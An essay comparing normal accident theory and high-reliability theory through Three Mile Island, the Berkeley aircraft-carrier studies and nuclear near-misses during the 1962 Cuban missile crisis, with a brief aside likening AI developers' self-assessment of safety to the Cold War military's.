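# Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory tested on nuclear command and control

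## The two theories, and why nuclear weapons are a test of them

In the study of organizations, normal accident theorists and high-reliability theorists disagree about whether people can run very dangerous technology for a long time without a disaster. The Yale sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in 1984, arguing that certain systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people manage them. High-reliability theory grew out of field studies that, according to Roberts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Its proponents hold that good design and management can keep even such systems safe. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety*, a history of accidents and false alarms in the United States nuclear arsenal, and concluded that the evidence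 favored normal accident theory. The high-reliability theorists disputed both his account of their work and his conclusion.

Sagan studied nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to watch for an attack, guard its nuclear weapons, and authorize and carry out their use. For most of the Cold War the organizations that ran this system also kept the records of its failures and judged how safe it was. Companies that build the most capable AI models are now in a similar position, which is one reason the dispute matters outside the military.

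### Three Mile Island and the "normal" accident

Perrow's theory began with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. The plant had a primary water circuit, which carried heat away from the reactor core under high pressure, and a secondary circuit, which took up that heat and produced steam to drive the turbine. *Book Review*, a set of Ohio University course notes on Perrow's book, gives the sequence of events. The secondary circuit's pumps stopped, probably because about a cup of leaked water had set off a false control signal. Emergency pumps started, but valves left closed after maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow. A repair tag hung over one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were closed. As heat built up, a relief valve on the primary circuit opened to let off pressure, as it should, but then stuck open. The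 light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. All of this took thirteen seconds. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and 32,000 gallons of coolant drained away.

The operators then followed their training and cut back the emergency injection of cold water, because their instruments suggested that the system was about to overfill. This made things worse, and over half the core melted. Perrow (2001), in *Accidents, Normal*, credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest. He also notes that three of the four failures had happened before, and that the staff could easily have handled any one of the four if it had occurred alone.

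From this Perrow drew the idea of a normal accident, or system accident, in which several small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw. The word "normal" causes confusion. In *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999 edition), he explains that it describes a property of the system, not how often accidents happen. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he writes. System accidents may be very rare, but he claims that a system of the wrong kind cannot eliminate them.

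Two properties make a system prone to normal accidents. Perrow introduces them with an example, retold in Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, of someone trying to get to an interview despite a series of trivial failures, each of which had a backup. The coffee pot cracks, and in the rush the car keys get locked inside the car. There is normally a spare key, but a friend has it. The neighbour's car has a dead generator. A labour dispute has stopped the buses, and as a result there are no taxis either.

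Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned ways that the people running it cannot readily see, as the coffee pot and the loaned key do. Tight coupling means that one event quickly forces the next, leaving little time or slack to step in. The example is tightly coupled because the interview has a fixed hour. If it could take place at any time that week, the same failures would only be an annoyance.

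Perrow lists more technical signs of complexity and tight coupling in industrial systems. Complexity rises when unrelated parts sit close together, when one component serves several functions (so that its failure disables them all), when operators must rely on indirect readings, and when nobody fully understands the process. Coupling is tight when a process cannot be delayed, when its steps must follow one order, and when any substitute or buffer must be designed in because there will be no time to improvise one. These are matters of degree. Even at Three Mile Island, the staff improvised by using two pumps for a job neither was built to do; one soon failed and the other ran for days.

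Perrow's definition of a normal accident is also narrower than people often assume. He classes most accidents as component failure accidents, in which a part breaks or somebody makes a large mistake, and which better effort could have prevented. His examples include the Challenger space shuttle, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. A disaster in a hazardous industry is therefore not by itself evidence for his theory, and neither is a bomber crash or false alarm in the nuclear record.

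### The chart, and where nuclear weapons sit on it

Perrow combined the two properties in a four-cell chart. An assembly line is loosely coupled and simple, or "linear", so a failure in the middle will not interact strangely with one near the end. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, since people understand what has broken but cannot isolate it. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Odd interactions are common, but another teacher can stand in for an absent one and a dean can reverse a bad decision. The remaining cell holds systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow put nuclear power plants, chemical plants, aircraft and space missions there, along with nuclear weapons accidents and military early warning, the sensors and computers that are supposed to detect an attack.

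Perrow thought that organizations running complex and tightly coupled systems could not solve a problem of authority. They need central control because events move fast in a tightly coupled system and only the top of the organization can see the whole. But they also need local control, because when a complex system has a strange combination of small faults, only the people at the equipment can make sense of it. An organization can hardly do both at once. He concluded that trying harder would not be enough for systems that could kill on a large scale, and that society should abandon, shrink or redesign them.

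The chart is the weakest part of the theory. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that it classifies whole industries, although engineers choose how tightly to couple each design. It also fits the accident record badly. Commercial aircraft are in the dangerous cell but have a very low accident rate, while oil refineries, which count as manufacturing, have a high one. Perrow partly conceded the weakness in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, saying he may have placed systems on the chart based on a rough idea of how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

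The circularity is probably less of a problem for nuclear weapons, because the case for classing them as complex and tightly coupled does not depend on counting accidents. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his published debate with the deterrence theorist Kenneth Waltz, Sagan argues that large arsenals and their command systems are complex by necessity and tightly coupled by design, so that they can retaliate promptly while under attack. The engineers' objection still applies in another way, because if people chose the tight coupling, they can loosen it. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, notes that some governments and experts have long asked for this through de-alerting, which means making the launch system slower to respond.

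### High-reliability theory as Sagan summarized it

A high-reliability organization runs hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious failures. The Berkeley researchers looked at examples such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control and asked what they had in common. Sagan took care to present their answer fairly. *High reliability organizations*, an essay on the two schools, quotes a passage in which he writes that the theorists accept that people are not perfectly rational. They believe a properly designed organization can make up for well-known human weaknesses and so act more rationally than any of its members. Sagan summarized their findings as four conditions.

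High-reliability theory requires leaders to put safety first, which means wanting to avoid serious failures altogether, making this clear to everyone below them, and paying for it. *Sagan (The origins of accidents)*, a set of Portuguese course slides on the book's opening chapter, adds the slogan "wealth is safe" to this condition, because a rich organization can afford precautions that a poor one skips.

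The organization also needs redundancy, meaning backup parts, people or channels that keep a system safe when others fail. Redundancy can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts. If two alarms each fail once in a hundred times, both will fail together only once in ten thousand times. This calculation holds only if the alarms fail independently, and much of the later argument depends on whether they do.

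High-reliability theorists argue that authority has to be decentralized, so that whoever is closest to a problem can act at once. The organization keeps these local decisions consistent through continuous operations and training, and through a strong culture built by recruitment and shared habits. In their view, this avoids Perrow's problem of authority, because people who have absorbed the same priorities don't need orders from the centre.

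Finally, the organization has to learn from error. Its members identify and correct the causes of accidents and near-misses, and they use simulations to find failures that have not happened yet. No designer gets a hazardous system right at the start, so an organization that meets the other conditions but cannot learn will keep its original mistakes.

Sagan defended the pessimists' view with arguments that went beyond Perrow's engineering. Perrow credits him with bringing out two factors that the original theory had underplayed, bounded rationality and group interest. Bounded rationality is the limited capacity of any organization to calculate, search for information and understand its own technology. Group interest matters because a large organization's decisions involve people who want safety and also people who want more output, a bigger unit or a promotion. In the debate with Waltz, Sagan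 argues that these interests sometimes lead organizations to add backups because they must be seen to act after an accident, or because the extra layer brings some unit a larger budget. The new layer can make the system harder to understand and hide a fault that disables several safeguards at once.

### Why a near-miss can teach the wrong lesson

A near-miss is an event that could have led to disaster but was stopped by a safeguard, a person's judgement or chance. In principle, an organization can learn from a near-miss without suffering the disaster. Sagan gave four reasons to think that organizations often fail to do so: ambiguous feedback, a political setting that rewards blame, faulty reporting, and secrecy.

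Feedback is ambiguous because the same event includes both a failure and a rescue, and it is seldom clear which matters more. The causes are also often obscure. Perrow describes how investigators find conditions A and B after an accident and blame it on them. Nobody visits the plants that had A and B but no accident, so a third condition, C, which may have been decisive, goes unnoticed. This mistake is even more tempting after a near-miss, when people repair the part that broke, note that the backup worked, and gain confidence in a system whose real weakness they have not found.

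The political setting gives an organization's leaders a reason to stop investigating a failure. Operator blame means attributing a failure to the error of the person nearest to it, without examining the design or the management. Sagan points out that this suits the people at the top because it clears them, and because firing an operator usually costs less than changing a procedure or a structure. At Three Mile Island, the operators took the blame for cutting back the emergency water, although they had been trained to do so. The false lesson is that the system is sound and needs better people. A manager who believes this will retrain or replace the crew and leave the underlying problems in place for the next one.

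Operators expect to be punished, which gives them a strong incentive not to report an incident, or to report a milder version of it. Strict discipline may make this worse. *Limites da Segurança*, a set of slides in Portuguese on the book's conclusions, lists the concealment of events among the effects of fear in a rigid organization. As fear grows, commanders receive fewer reports and mistake the improving statistics for safety.

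Secrecy impedes learning even when everybody is honest, because what one unit learns doesn't reach the unit that needs it. Perrow gives an example of this failure from civil aviation, where nothing was classified. In 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misread a confusing map and the controllers' messages. United Airlines had already warned its own pilots about this hazard through an internal reporting programme, but TWA had no such programme. In a nuclear command, rules about classification and the "need to know" deliberately restrict what units can learn from each other. Each unit is then likely to treat its own near-miss as a freak event, because it cannot see that other units have had the same one.

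Aviation's later experience is a reason not to be too pessimistic. In the late 1960s the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, had sponsored a reporting scheme that was supposed to be free of punishment, but pilots and controllers did not support it. After the Virginia crash the regulator tried again. It let the space agency NASA supervise the scheme, NASA hired an outside contractor to run it, and people who reported got immunity except in extreme cases. By Perrow's account the new scheme succeeded, drawing over 4,000 reports a year. Even an honest organization would struggle with ambiguity, but blame, silence and much of the secrecy depend on who receives a report and what happens to the person who files it, and people can change both. It is less clear whether the military could have changed them in the same way, with secrets to keep and a chain of command to preserve.

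### The arsenal as a hard test

A theory gains the most support when it holds in a case where it was expected to fail. Sagan chose the American nuclear arsenal because it looked like the best possible case for high-reliability theory and a poor one for Perrow's normal accident theory.

The Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, could afford backup equipment, constant exercises and selected personnel on a scale that few private companies could match. Top government leaders also made preventing an accidental nuclear war a priority, because they and their families would be among the dead, whereas a chemical company's directors can live far from the plant.

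The discipline and isolation of the nuclear forces make them an even harder test for normal accident theory. Perrow had objected that the strong culture high-reliability theorists favored resembled military life, with its intense socialization and separation from society, and that a democracy would not accept this in civilian industry. That objection does not apply to the nuclear forces, which were already military. If a culture of reliability can exist anywhere, it should exist on a bomber base, whose members live and train together and obey orders.

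The record also favored high-reliability theory, since there had been no accidental war and no accidental nuclear detonation. Secrecy favored it too, because an organization that classifies its mistakes leaves fewer for a historian to find. According to the slides on Sagan's conclusions, he began the study as something of an optimist, thinking that a serious nuclear accident was a remote possibility and that the organizations learned by trial and error.

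The nuclear arsenal had more resources than most hazardous industries, but its task also conflicted more with safety. The armed forces had to keep weapons that would always work when properly ordered and never go off otherwise, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces the passage in which Sagan describes this as a demand for the impossible and denies that the problems he found came from incompetent organizations. High-reliability theorists could fairly say that this conflict with safety makes the arsenal a less than ideal case for demonstrating their theory.

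Sagan set out the rival claims in a table, which Borrie reproduces. In condensed form, and with Sagan's later argument about culture in place of Perrow's objection to military discipline, they come to this:

| Matter | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents | Good design and management can prevent them | Inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems |
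| Safety as a goal | Comes first | Competes with other goals |
| Redundancy | Makes the whole safer than its parts | Adds hidden interactions and encourages risk-taking |
| Authority | People on the spot can decide quickly and well | The system needs local and central control at once |
| Culture | Produces the right response without orders | Can protect reputations and hide mistakes |
| Training | Practice and simulation keep operations reliable | Nobody can train for the unimagined or the politically unpalatable |
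| After an error | People find the cause and correct it | People deny responsibility, report badly and rewrite the history |

These claims are hard to test against a record with no catastrophe, because Perrow expects catastrophes to be rare even where dangerous failures are common. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the country over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None killed people on that scale, because the other necessary conditions, such as the wind and a crowd nearby, did not coincide with the leak. Perrow's argument is plausible, but it means that even a long record without a catastrophe can never quite refute him.

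Sagan thought any estimate of the risk had to include near-misses, because nuclear weapons had existed for only about fifty years, in few hands, and things that have never happened before happen all the time in history. But both sides can cite near-misses as evidence. Leveson and colleagues observe that a reader can take Sagan's collection of close calls as proof of how lucky the world has been or of how well defended the system is. The course slides on his first chapter call this a Catch-22. Every near-miss is by definition an accident that did not happen, so the more of them a historian finds, the more often the system appears to have worked.

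Sagan looked for situations in which the two theories gave opposite predictions, used normal accident theory to identify beforehand where safety problems ought to occur, and then searched the archives, many of them formerly classified, for signs of such problems. He also checked whether each of the high-reliability conditions was present and whether it had made any difference. This method relies on the details of each close call rather than the number of them. A close call supports high-reliability theory if a safeguard stopped it as the designers intended, and normal accident theory if a backup caused it or if it ended well because somebody ignored a procedure or the weather was favourable. What people did in the following months is also evidence, and perhaps better evidence, because a bomb may fail to explode by luck, but luck cannot explain why nobody changed the design afterwards.

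## Aircraft carriers and air traffic control: the evidence for high reliability

The best evidence for high-reliability theory comes from American aircraft carriers in the 1980s, where young, mostly inexperienced crews very rarely made serious errors when launching and landing jets. Three Berkeley academics went to sea to find out how. Todd La Porte was a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the Marines, Karlene Roberts was an organizational psychologist, and Gene Rochlin had trained as a physicist and written on the politics of plutonium. According to Bourrier's *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (2011), La Porte and Perrow had both served on a commission that President Carter requested after Three Mile Island, so the two schools grew partly out of the same accident. The Berkeley group took Perrow's reasoning seriously. Organization theory at the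 time implied that certain very demanding organizations would eventually fail, and the group wanted to know why some hadn't.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) named three high-reliability organizations: the federal air traffic control system, the electricity grid operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and flight operations on the Navy's carriers. The group later added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The project began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier Carl Vinson. Roberts recalls that managers from all three organizations felt there that they faced the same challenges.

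The carrier fieldwork lasted three years. The researchers went to sea for five to ten days at a time on the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, following the ships under four captains from training off California to the South China Sea. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned in the tower how to launch and recover aircraft. They typed up their notes every few hours when the pace allowed. Roberts writes that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value because they require the researcher to already know the basics of what is going on. The group published little about its fieldwork methods, so it is hard for others to check how it got from its notes to its conclusions.

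### What the safety figures cover

Four engines control the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft. Crews must set each engine by hand for the weight and speed of the incoming plane. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can pull out the plane's tailhook, and if it is too light, the plane can roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

In April 1987, with the researchers aboard, the Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing. Those landings had required about a million individual settings of the arresting gear, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one. On the newer Carl Vinson, nobody could recall a reportable incident of any kind in the first 70,000 landings. Experienced chiefs guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. From this, Rochlin and colleagues estimated an error rate of about one in a million,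 roughly the chance of a mid-air collision on a domestic airline flight.

These numbers are impressive, but a million trials without a failure are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about three in a million, so the Enterprise's record fits the fleet estimate without proving it. The fleet estimate depends on people's memories. More seriously, the researchers mention in a footnote that setting errors which somebody caught and corrected were "nonreportable", so nobody documented them. The Navy therefore had no count of near-misses in the routine that gives high-reliability theory its best statistic. Crews may well have learned from these errors by talking about them, but no one could have used the records to see whether the errors were becoming more common.

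Over a longer period, Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* gives Navy figures of 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. These are totals rather than rates, and the fleet also shrank, but by far less than a factor of a hundred. Some of the improvement must be due to better engineering, since the postwar Navy introduced angled flight decks, a lens system to guide pilots' landings, and approach radar. The totals don't show how much of the improvement came from these changes and how much from good organization.

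### What the researchers saw on deck

A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations the researchers found the crew working more like a group of colleagues, without the constant formal orders and salutes they had expected. Events on the deck move too fast to appeal up the chain of command, so even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority and the duty to stop operations if he sees a danger. Superiors may later review and even criticize his decision, but they will not penalize him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him publicly if he was right.

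Roberts describes a wider pattern in which decisions follow rank during routine work but move to whoever has the relevant expertise when the tempo rises or an emergency begins. Senior people then watch and step in only if they see something about to go wrong. This directly answers Perrow's problem of authority, because the carrier crews switched between central and local control, and everyone knew which was in force. It also removes one of the main reasons for selective reporting, since a sailor who will not be punished for a false alarm has little reason to wait until he is sure.

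Crew members on deck also cross-checked one another. Nearly everyone involved in landing an aircraft took part in continuous talk over several channels. It sounded at first like meaningless chatter to the researchers, but they later realized that experienced crew members were monitoring it for departures from the expected routine more than listening to it. As many as a dozen people around the ship might follow the arresting-gear settings, and crew in two separate places repeated them aloud.

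The arrangement of the arresting gear also made it less likely that backups would fail together. The four engines were in different compartments with separate teams, so a slip by one team could not spread to the others. All four could be wrong together only if the tower gave them the wrong information, and the Navy had placed further independent checks there. When an error gets through this kind of cross-checking, several people have missed it, so an investigator can't easily blame one careless man. It is also hard for anyone to give a milder account afterwards, because a dozen others heard what happened.

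Rochlin and colleagues came to think that high turnover helped carriers operate reliably, though it looked like a weakness. About half the officers left each year, and almost the entire crew changed every forty months. With so many newcomers, training never stopped, and all but the most junior people were teaching while still learning themselves. Young officers brought new ideas and old chiefs defended the established way, so even standard procedures were repeatedly scrutinized. The researchers thought that a stable, unchallenged workforce would be more likely to grow complacent. People also carried lessons from ship to ship, often as "sea stories", which is one way for a unit to learn about another's near-misses. However, useful innovations sometimes disappeared when the person who made them left.

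Constant practice at sea can also reveal design faults that an investigator might otherwise blame on the operator. The first crew of one new carrier could not arrange the parked aircraft effectively. They directed the work from a room that contained a model of the deck. The builders had installed the model at right angles to the real deck, and it obstructed the handling officer's view from his only window. An investigator who looked only at the jammed deck could easily have concluded that the handling officer was incompetent.

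The carrier study offers weaker evidence that the Navy gave people credit for reporting their own mistakes. The Navy's rule protected a sailor who stopped operations, presumably even if he did so because of his own mistake, but Rochlin and colleagues describe no such case. The incentives they mention were for reporting successful innovations. The crews they observed were good at alerting everyone to a visible hazard, but it is less clear that they would report an error they had already quietly corrected.

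The openness on deck, where a sailor could stop a landing without penalty, also did not extend to the ship's reports about its own readiness. A captain who reported that his ship was unfit to sail had no comparable protection. The researchers called the Navy a "can-do" organization, visibly reluctant to admit it was not ready until the situation was already dangerous. One carrier they observed lost two weeks of its training period to save money and had to finish training during a demanding exercise. The risks were visibly higher, but the referees adjusted their evaluation to compensate, and the crew succeeded. The Enterprise ran aground on Bishop Rock off San Diego, perhaps partly because two exercises that were usually separate had been combined.

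### The five hallmarks

Karl Weick, an organizational theorist who joined the Berkeley researchers early on, later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe to turn findings like these into five hallmarks of a high-reliability organization. Its members are preoccupied with failure, so they treat a small lapse as a symptom of something larger. They are reluctant to simplify, so they are slow to accept a convenient explanation such as a careless operator. They are sensitive to operations, which means they pay attention to what is happening at the front line. They are committed to resilience, because some errors will get through and they must be able to recover. When something goes wrong, they defer to expertise over rank.

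The hallmarks have been far more popular than the fieldwork behind them. Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (2011) describes how "high reliability" became a marketing label for organizations that cared about their safety, their public image or both. The Berkeley group had not set out to give recommendations. Rochlin regretted the name because it implied that the researchers had measured these organizations against some absolute standard. He suggested "reliability-seeking" instead, a term that does not imply that an organization has achieved reliability.

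### Were these systems tightly coupled?

A safe system counts against Perrow's theory only if it is both complex and tightly coupled. Leveson and colleagues deny that most of the Berkeley sites met both conditions. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. Controllers divide the sky into sectors that barely interact, limit what passes between sectors, and keep aircraft far enough apart that there is time to correct a mistake. On a carrier in peacetime, officers can delay aircraft or send them elsewhere.

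The Berkeley researchers had already conceded much of this. Their 1987 article notes that controllers deliberately stay well within the limits of what is possible, with fixed rules such as five-mile spacing. Rochlin's draft working paper *The Case for Experiential Knowledge* (1989) reports that all the systems the group had studied put considerable effort into spare resources and buffers. Operators feared that new automation would remove this slack, along with the small errors that taught them how to avoid large ones.

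The objection seems right about air traffic control and only partly right about carriers. A flight schedule has slack but a jet's landing has none, and the sailors setting the arresting gear had very little time to correct a mistake. Even so, the Berkeley sites show that people can build slack into a hazardous system and protect it for years, which is valuable and which engineers could try elsewhere. They do not prove that good organization makes tight coupling safe.

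Leveson and colleagues note that the sailor who can halt flight-deck operations can decide only to stop. Because stopping is almost always safe, he doesn't need to understand the whole system. Even in civil aviation, breaking off an action is not always safe. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. The difficulty is much greater in nuclear command. An officer may have only minutes to tell whether a warning is real. Ignoring a false warning prevents a disaster, but ignoring a real one means failing at the job for which the force exists.

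The researchers also saw the carriers only in peacetime, when flying was mainly for training and commanders could call off operations in bad weather without serious consequences. In war, strategic goals could override the safety of the crew and even of the ship. Leveson and colleagues overstate this contrast when they write that peacetime operations involved no conflict with safety, and they later admit they are unsure about training. The shortened training period is a clear example of such a conflict.

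### Sites chosen because they were safe

The Berkeley group decided in advance that its sites were highly reliable and then looked for what they had in common. Roberts acknowledges that most research in the field still works this way. The method can show that a safe organization cross-checks its decisions, but without a comparison group of failed organizations it cannot show that cross-checking made the organization safe. Some organizations with the same habits may have had disasters, and this method would have missed them.

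The group also studied parts of organizations, such as flight operations, which are only one of a carrier's activities. Roberts worries that by looking at subunits they may have solved the wrong problem. For example, the researchers had chosen Pacific Gas and Electric's electricity operations as a model of reliability, but she lists the explosion of the company's pipeline at San Bruno, California, among recent failures of reliability.

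Perrow also accused the researchers of "going native", and the 1987 article gives that charge some support. It appeared in the Navy's professional journal, thanked the Navy as a gracious host, and argued for protecting time at sea from budget cuts. But it also described the grounding and the Navy's reluctance to admit unreadiness, so it was hardly publicity for the Navy.

The evidence is also limited because the sites had unusually favourable conditions for learning. In a 1991 paper, *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that such organizations have nearly full technical knowledge of their operations and relatively stable processes. Leveson and colleagues reply that few hazardous systems meet these conditions, and that with knowledge this complete, ordinary safety engineering can provide much of the safety. Feedback was also plentiful. During heavy flying,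 a carrier's crew might set the arresting engines between 600 and 1,000 times a day, and they would see within seconds if a setting was badly wrong. The nuclear forces could rehearse a launch as often as they liked, but they never received this kind of feedback from a real one.

Roberts admits that the group knew little about the history of its sites, and that all of them had taken many years to reach the standard the researchers saw. The carriers had relied heavily on trial and error, although high-reliability theorists often define these organizations as ones that cannot, since the first error might be the last trial. When jets replaced propeller aircraft after the war, crews had to learn the new procedures on the job, at sea. Rochlin and colleagues call the Navy's written guidelines "the book of historical errors", and they expected that the Soviet Navy, which was then building its first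 large carriers, would lose lives while it learned. The Navy could survive the loss of 776 aircraft in a year and use what it learned to make later flying safer. A nuclear force cannot learn from accidental wars, so it has to learn mostly from near-misses.

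## The Cuban missile crisis: the near-misses of October 1962 and what was learned from them

American nuclear forces came closer to a war footing during the Cuban missile crisis than at any other time in the Cold War. On October 14, 1962, an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on October 22, and on October 28 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Meanwhile, the American armed forces had raised their readiness on the DEFCON scale, which runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 when war is imminent. Most forces went to DEFCON 3, and the Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2. Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that by October 24 the command had 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready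 to strike Soviet targets. It kept 65 armed bombers in the air at all times.

People are at their most careful during an alert like this, which should help prevent accidents. But the alert also speeds everything up and connects units that have never worked together, and Sagan expected this to cause trouble. Much of his evidence came from five incidents. The important facts about each are what failed, what stopped the failure from going further, who heard about it, and what anybody changed afterwards.

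### The intruder at Duluth

On October 22 the Air Defense Command, which ran the fighters and radars meant to stop Soviet bombers, loaded its interceptors with their wartime weapons and sent many of them to outlying airfields so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Many of the planes carried nuclear rockets for use against formations of bombers. McMullen, Volan and colleagues explain in *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis, October-December 1962*, the command's classified history, that the plan for the northern airfields assumed a stay of a few hours, but the planes stayed for a month. Runways, fences and telephone links were often poor, and the Air National Guard units that had to support the planes lacked the staff and equipment to do so.

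Around midnight on October 25, a guard at the air defense control center in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence and shot at it. The sabotage alarm went out across the region. The intruder was a large animal, probably a bear. In Sagan's account, the alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin was miswired, so the pilots there heard the klaxon that meant a Soviet attack. They knew the command was not holding practice alerts, so they started their engines. An officer called Duluth, learned of the mistake, and drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. Sagan repeated this account in an interview for Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021), which also quotes Dan Barry, a pilot who remembered waiting on the tarmac at Volk Field and almost expecting to see incoming missiles.

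McMullen and colleagues instead place the mistake at Duluth. They write that when the klaxon went off there, the 11th Fighter Interceptor Squadron could not tell which signal it was hearing and sent out its alert aircraft as a precaution. The jets got the order to return before they left the ground. The command then changed the klaxon system at Duluth to prevent a repeat.

Both versions may be true. By then the squadron had some aircraft at Volk Field and others still at Duluth, and the command's historians give the Duluth scramble only as an example of the alarm's effects. Barry's memory supports Volk Field. Later retellings add little because popular lists tend to be copied from Sagan. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, for instance, openly follows his book wherever sources disagree. In both versions, the alarm for a trespasser was too easily confused with the alarm for war, and as a result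 nuclear-armed jets prepared to take off.

Someone who checked before acting stopped them. In Sagan's version he had to use a car, perhaps because the outlying bases did not yet have control tower crews around the clock. The command's written history recorded the incident, and somebody repaired the equipment at Duluth. But if Sagan is right about Volk Field, the faulty wiring there would have remained unless someone fixed it separately.

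### A missile test and a spy flight that nobody cancelled

Crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California spent the first days of the crisis putting nuclear warheads on missiles there. One Atlas missile kept its test nose cone because it was due for a test launch that week. A crew launched it on schedule at 4 a.m. on October 26, without further orders from Washington. Michael Krepon, who quotes Sagan's account in *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), guesses that the base commander did not connect the test with the crisis, or perhaps wanted to send Moscow a message.

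The launch triggered no safeguard, because everyone at the base was following the plan. A Soviet observer who knew that the neighboring missiles now carried warheads might have taken it for the first shot of a war. Krepon points out that the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellites in 1962, so the danger passed because the Soviets probably couldn't see the launch. Senior officials in Washington didn't know about it either. The military changed its practice only after a different test, when a missile fired from Florida during the crisis nearly fooled the crew of a New Jersey radar watching for launches from Cuba. It then postponed further tests of this kind until the crisis was over.

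The day after the Vandenberg launch, a second peacetime routine led to a more serious incident. Both countries were testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere that month, and American U-2s were flying to the North Pole to collect radioactive samples from the Soviet tests. Nobody in the White House or at the top of the Pentagon had considered what might happen if one got lost. The National Security Archive (2008), drawing on research by the journalist Michael Dobbs, reconstructs the flight of Captain Charles Maultsby, who left Alaska at 4 a.m. Washington time on October 27. Halfway to the Pole, the northern lights blinded him and he had trouble taking fixes on the stars. At about noon, when he should have been landing, he crossed into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka peninsula.

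Soviet fighters took off from two airfields to intercept Maultsby. The Strategic Air Command could follow the chase because the United States was listening in on Soviet air defense communications, but this ability was so secret that the command could not tell him what it knew. Navigators turned him around by telling him to steer until he saw Orion's belt off his right wingtip. Two American F-102 fighters armed with nuclear warheads took off to meet him. He ran out of fuel as he left Soviet airspace, glided for nearly an hour, and landed in Alaska at 2:25 p.m.

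According to the reconstruction, the Soviet pilots tried to shoot down the American pilot and were unable to, although some retellings credit them with holding their fire. The Soviet leadership's restraint seems to have mattered more. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that the intruder could easily have passed for a nuclear bomber, but the leadership had not acted as if it were one. If the American F-102s had met the Soviet fighters, little except the American pilots' own discipline would have kept them from firing a nuclear weapon.

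Defense Secretary Robert McNamara did not learn that the plane was missing until 1:41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after it had entered Soviet airspace, and he telephoned Kennedy four minutes later. Maultsby's own commander did not know about the flight until Strategic Air Command headquarters called and demanded to know what his plane was doing over Russia. ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war* reports that Kennedy laughed and said there is always somebody who doesn't get the word. The remark is a mild case of operator blame, because nobody had sent word to stop the flights.

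McNamara dealt with the immediate danger by recalling a second U-2 that was already on its way to the Pole and cancelling all the sampling flights. He also ordered an investigation, but 46 years later the Air Force still had not published the findings. According to the National Security Archive, the official history of Maultsby's unit describes his flight as "100 per cent successful". Maultsby's flight and the Vandenberg launch both went ahead because they were still on a peacetime schedule. If Washington had heard about the launch when it happened, somebody might have asked what else was still on a peacetime schedule, and there would have been about a day to find the sampling flights.

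### The first Minutemen

In October 1962, the Strategic Air Command was installing its first Minuteman missiles, new solid-fuel weapons that it could keep ready to fire at all times, at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. To guard against unauthorized use, engineers had designed the system to require launch commands from two separate underground control centers, each with a two-person crew. The first ten missiles had only one usable center. According to Hallsell's *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* (2021), General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, told the wing commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch them anyway. Andrus's men wired the critical part of a second launch control unit into the one center so that a double crew could turn four keys at once. The first missile went on alert on the afternoon of October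 27, and all ten were on alert five days later.

The contractors had not finished their tests, and the maintenance crew had never seen a live nuclear warhead. The Strategic Air Command was worried about an accidental launch and asked for an immediate technical evaluation, which the system passed. Even so, the command had crews close the heavy steel lids over the silos, disconnect them, and lock them by hand, so that a missile that fired by accident would explode in its silo. If a real launch order came, men on the surface would have to reconnect the explosive charges that blew the lids open, then escape in a waiting truck. Andrus later said the wing was nervous because 99 percent certainty against an inadvertent launch was not good enough when the alternative was a world war. *Appendix 3.4 Wing I and 564 SMS Chronology* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016), in its entry for October 27, describes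 the missiles as closer to "emergency combat status than true alert".

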